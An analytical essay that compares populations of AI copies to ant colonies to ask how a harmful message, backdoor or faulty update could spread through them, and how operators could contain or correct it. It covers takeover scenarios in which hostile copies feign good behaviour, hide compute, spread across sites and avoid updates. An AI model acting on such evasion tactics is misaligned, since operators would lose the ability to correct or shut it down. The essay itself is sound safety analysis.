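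Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so whoever has just trained a model usually has enough to run a great many copies. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, supposes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

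Karnofsky argues that this many AIs could overpower humanity even if none were cleverer than a skilled person. He assumes they would coordinate against humans and says little about how, beyond noting that they could email each other. His estimate is a reason to expect many copies, but not evidence that they would act together.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives reasons why copies of emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain, might coordinate well. An owner could save an emulation at its most productive, make a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that accept such sacrifices for shared aims. Going back to the saved version also stops the copies' values from drifting apart, so a government could staff an army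 or police force with copies that all had the same tested loyalties.

In his abstract for a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compares such groups to the social insects. Nobody has built a human brain emulation, so his argument is theoretical. Operators can already copy and restore AI models in the way he describes, but the copies may not share stable aims.

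In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs. A central model sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. The copies exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing messages, so they hardly ever misunderstand each other, and the firm can "instantly propagate ideas across the organization". Patel is 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

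### The case that coordination is a weakness

A firm that can spread a good idea instantly can presumably spread a bad one just as fast. Several researchers have argued that populations of similar, connected AI agents are fragile. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Those agents would have the same security holes and tend to fail in the same situations.

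Hammond and colleagues also warn that an attack on one agent could cascade to others. They cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents by ordinary contact. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the population. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it passes a million after 20 steps, and a network twice as large needs one more.

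*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the problems that arise when agents run on the same model. One such problem is that agents can agree on a wrong answer, which makes it look reliable. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) adds that collaboration can become a liability in cooperative systems because agents pass errors and false information to each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities in its definition of multi-agent risk.

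These works mostly concern accidents and attacks that affect AI systems people rely on. The same reasoning suggests that a hostile AI population would also be fragile, and Karnofsky concedes part of this. He writes that if the AIs' hostility became obvious, humans could greatly reduce the AI population by shutting down the few places that hold most of the servers.

Nobody seems to have used poison baits, false trails or ant mills to argue that one intervention could reach every AI copy. The comparison is therefore an inference from separate experiments, most of which did not involve AI.

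In those experiments, an intervention spread furthest when the ants accepted what came through the channel and were all susceptible to it. It also spread further if the ants passed it on before it took effect and if nothing corrected the problem sooner. Baits often failed when one of these conditions was missing, as when Argentine ants fell ill and stopped visiting boric acid baits. The conditions come from a handful of species and may not be complete, but it is reasonable to ask whether they hold for AI copies.

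### Messages that do not weaken

An AI copy can check a message against other information, whereas an ant cannot test a droplet for a poison it does not taste. But agents often skip this check, as some did on OpenAI's board. If every copy had to verify every message, each would gain little from the others' work.

A digital message can also be copied a thousand times without weakening, whereas a poison that halves in concentration at each exchange soon becomes harmless. This is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of channel, and it makes it much easier for one message to reach many AI copies.

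A message loses accuracy if each copy rewrites it. Hammond and colleagues had the model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous one, and tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6 percent per rewrite. This is far less than the loss in the halving example. A short instruction or a piece of code would last longer, because copies can quote it exactly.

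Signed messages help a copy reject an impostor. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. A copy that has accepted a falsehood as true will sign it and pass it on. In a colony like Aswale's, signing would therefore have stopped most saboteurs if they came from outside, but not honest members that had already been misled.

### How alike the copies are

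Copies with the same weights should be more uniformly susceptible than ants in a colony, which differ in age, size and how much they have eaten. But a message that misleads a copy working on accounts may not affect one that is translating a novel, and a copy that has already read the correct answer may reject a false one.

An operator can add more variety by running several models, though Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Saved earlier versions also add variety, which helps if a recent update introduced the flaw but not if it dates from the original training.

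Differences in role matter less among AI copies than among ants. Any machine that runs the model needs access to the weights, and anyone who controls the weights can start more copies. No copy is therefore as hard to replace as a queen, and an attacker could not end the population by destroying a single one. The nearest equivalent to a queen is the system that stores the official weights and sends out updates, but the population can survive the loss of that system if the weights also exist elsewhere.

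### The race between spread and repair

A poison bait spreads through a colony only if it causes no symptoms for hours. AI copies can exchange messages in seconds, so a harmful message needs a much shorter delay before its effects appear. It may need no delay, because a copy that has accepted a false belief usually keeps working and writing to others as before.

Some faults could stay hidden for much longer. Hammond and colleagues cite research on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a model receives a particular input. Testers who did not know the input might find nothing wrong with the copies for months. However, a fault that makes a copy crash at once cannot spread by messages, because the copy never sends one.

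Repair can also be much faster than in an ant colony, which may need weeks to rear new workers. Once an operator knows which copies have the fault, it can replace each one with a clean copy from a saved file in minutes. Finding the faulty copies may take longer, since Hammond and colleagues note that a failed component can be hard to detect or locate in a system of many agents. One expert in the 2026 survey also feared that agents would exploit weaknesses faster than humans could intervene.

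With regular resets of the kind Shulman proposed, the operator would not need to find the affected copies. But a reset copy that returns to the same message board can pick up the same message again, so the operator also has to remove it from the board. A false belief may last longest where the copies read little except each other's work. Patel similarly thinks automated firms will need an outside test of their plans, such as profit and loss, because internal planning can drift from reality.

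### When an outbreak dies out

Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of others that each infected individual infects. For AI copies, *R* depends on how many others a copy contacts, how many of those accept the message and pass it on, and how long the copy stays affected. Suppose an affected copy writes to ten others an hour, 5 percent of them accept the message, and the operator repairs each affected copy after four hours. Then *R* = 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2.

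If *R* is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. At *R* = 0.8, one affected copy leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total comes to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, whether the population has a thousand members or a billion.

If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until it runs short of unaffected copies. In a well-mixed population, where any copy is equally likely to contact any other, the share *z* that it eventually reaches satisfies

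z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For *R* = 2, the solution is about 80 percent. When 80 percent of the copies have each sent two effective messages, copies have received an average of 1.6 each. Because the messages land at random, some copies get several and about 20 percent get none.

| *R* | Share of copies eventually affected | Share that must be immune to bring *R* down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | almost none | none |
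| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |

If half of the copies are immune, half of the messages have no effect and *R* falls from 2 to 1. A large outbreak can then no longer develop, although a small one may persist. The immune copies protect the others too, because they don't pass the message on. Repairing affected copies after two hours instead of four would also halve *R*.

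Partial immunity is much less useful. If half of the copies run a second model that accepts the message 60 percent as often as the first, *R* falls only to 1.6, and the outbreak still reaches about 61 percent of all copies.

Dividing copies into groups can contain an outbreak that spreads freely inside each group, but only if the separation is nearly complete. Suppose a million copies are split into 1,000 groups of 1,000, with *R* = 2 inside every group. An outbreak in one group would affect about 800 copies. If each of those had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the message to another group, the first group would pass it to 0.8 other groups on average, and the outbreak would usually end after a few groups. If the chance were 1 in 200, the first group would pass it to four others on average, and the outbreak could reach most of the population.

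Real populations are less evenly mixed. One copy can reach hundreds of readers with a single post on a popular message board, so *R* can be very high for a few copies and close to zero for the rest. The figures are best used as a guide to which defences matter and how much of each an operator might need.

### Why a central update needs no chain

An update from the operator does not depend on *R*, because the operator sends new weights or instructions straight to every copy and no copy has to pass anything on. A fault in the update can also take effect immediately, as it did when CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers. Ants have no comparable channel, and even mirex dropped from aircraft had to pass from foragers to the queen.

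A copy that rejects a harmful message also protects the copies it would have misled, but a copy that fails to install a harmful update protects only itself. If half of the copies install the update, half are affected, and there is no threshold below which the problem disappears.

The best protection is probably to release updates in stages, as Hammond and colleagues recommend. If an operator with a million copies updates 1 percent of them first and finds a fault during the trial, the fault has affected only 10,000 copies. But the trial has to last longer than the fault takes to show. OpenAI needed three days to begin withdrawing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, so a one-day trial might have missed the flattery. Staged release also delays urgent repairs to most copies.

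### Correcting a population or corrupting it

An operator that discovered harmful aims in a model could replace it everywhere through the update channel. An attacker who controlled that channel could replace a well-behaved model with a harmful one just as quickly, and an operator could do the same by mistake. Shulman likewise thought the identical, loyal copies in his superorganisms could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or uphold a democratic constitution, but could also create a permanent totalitarian state.

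In practice, correcting every copy and corrupting every copy may not be equally easy. The operator has an advantage because it already has access to the update system, which an attacker would have to break into, and it can keep clean copies of the weights offline. But a correction has to make the model behave well across a huge range of situations, while an attacker may need it to behave badly in only one.

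Shutting down hostile copies and attacking useful ones also differ in how many copies they must reach. If a shutdown stopped 99.9 percent of a million hostile copies, the remaining 1,000 could grow back to more than a million in ten days by doubling every day, provided they found enough computers to run on. An attack on useful copies might do serious harm by reaching only 1 percent of them, although the operator could rebuild the population from the survivors.

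A copy's willingness to accept an update could matter most. Well-behaved copies have no reason to resist an update from their operator, but copies with harmful aims might try to avoid it, so the update channel could work least well on the copies that most need correcting. Avoiding an update would be difficult for copies running on the operator's computers, because whoever controls the machines can replace the model without its cooperation. The operator cannot do this to stolen copies on someone else's machines.

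### Whether capable copies would prepare for this

Capable copies might foresee the weakness and protect themselves. AI copies can change their rules within a day, as agents on OpenAI's board did when they began to sign their messages. Ants rely on defences that evolved slowly, and an army ant cannot decide to follow trails less closely to avoid a mill.

Karnofsky assumes this kind of foresight when he responds to the idea that humans could just switch hostile AIs off. He expects the AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning. In the meantime, they could recruit people to rent servers for them or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. They could also spread across several sites, so that losing one would not wipe out the population. The scenario is speculative, but it does not require any copy to be smarter than a competent human planner.

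Such precautions would reduce the coordination that made the copies powerful. Patel's copies can exchange internal representations without loss because they are identical. If they ran on different models for safety, they might have to go back to writing messages. Isolated groups would repeat each other's work, and a group that missed a change of plan could act at the wrong time. Every check takes time away from a copy's task.

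*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination as fundamental to the field. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an observed "multi-agent security tax", in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but also make agents collaborate less efficiently and perform worse. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues had used the phrase in the title of a 2025 conference paper. Shulman accepted a similar trade-off in his plan for joint inspection teams from rival superorganisms. He suggested restricting their messages to short, public ones to prevent secret codes.

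The more output that checks and isolation take away, the more the counter-claim weakens Karnofsky's argument. If they halved the output of 300 million copies, the copies would still do the work of 150 million, so the lost output alone would not make such a population harmless. Some protections also need few resources. Signing a message takes a fraction of a second, and a saved version needs only storage space. Keeping groups apart and maintaining models with different weaknesses are likely to need much more, but they deal with faults a signature cannot catch.

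Foresight may also fail in many copies at once, much as hundreds of agents on OpenAI's board shared a mistaken belief about how they were scored. If the copies checked their own defences for holes, they could all miss the same one. Outside models might find it, but the copies would have to trust advice from systems that did not share their aims.

Operators of useful copies face the same trade-off. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents in a system normally all run on one base model, because using several models takes more resources and a single model is easier to maintain and predict.
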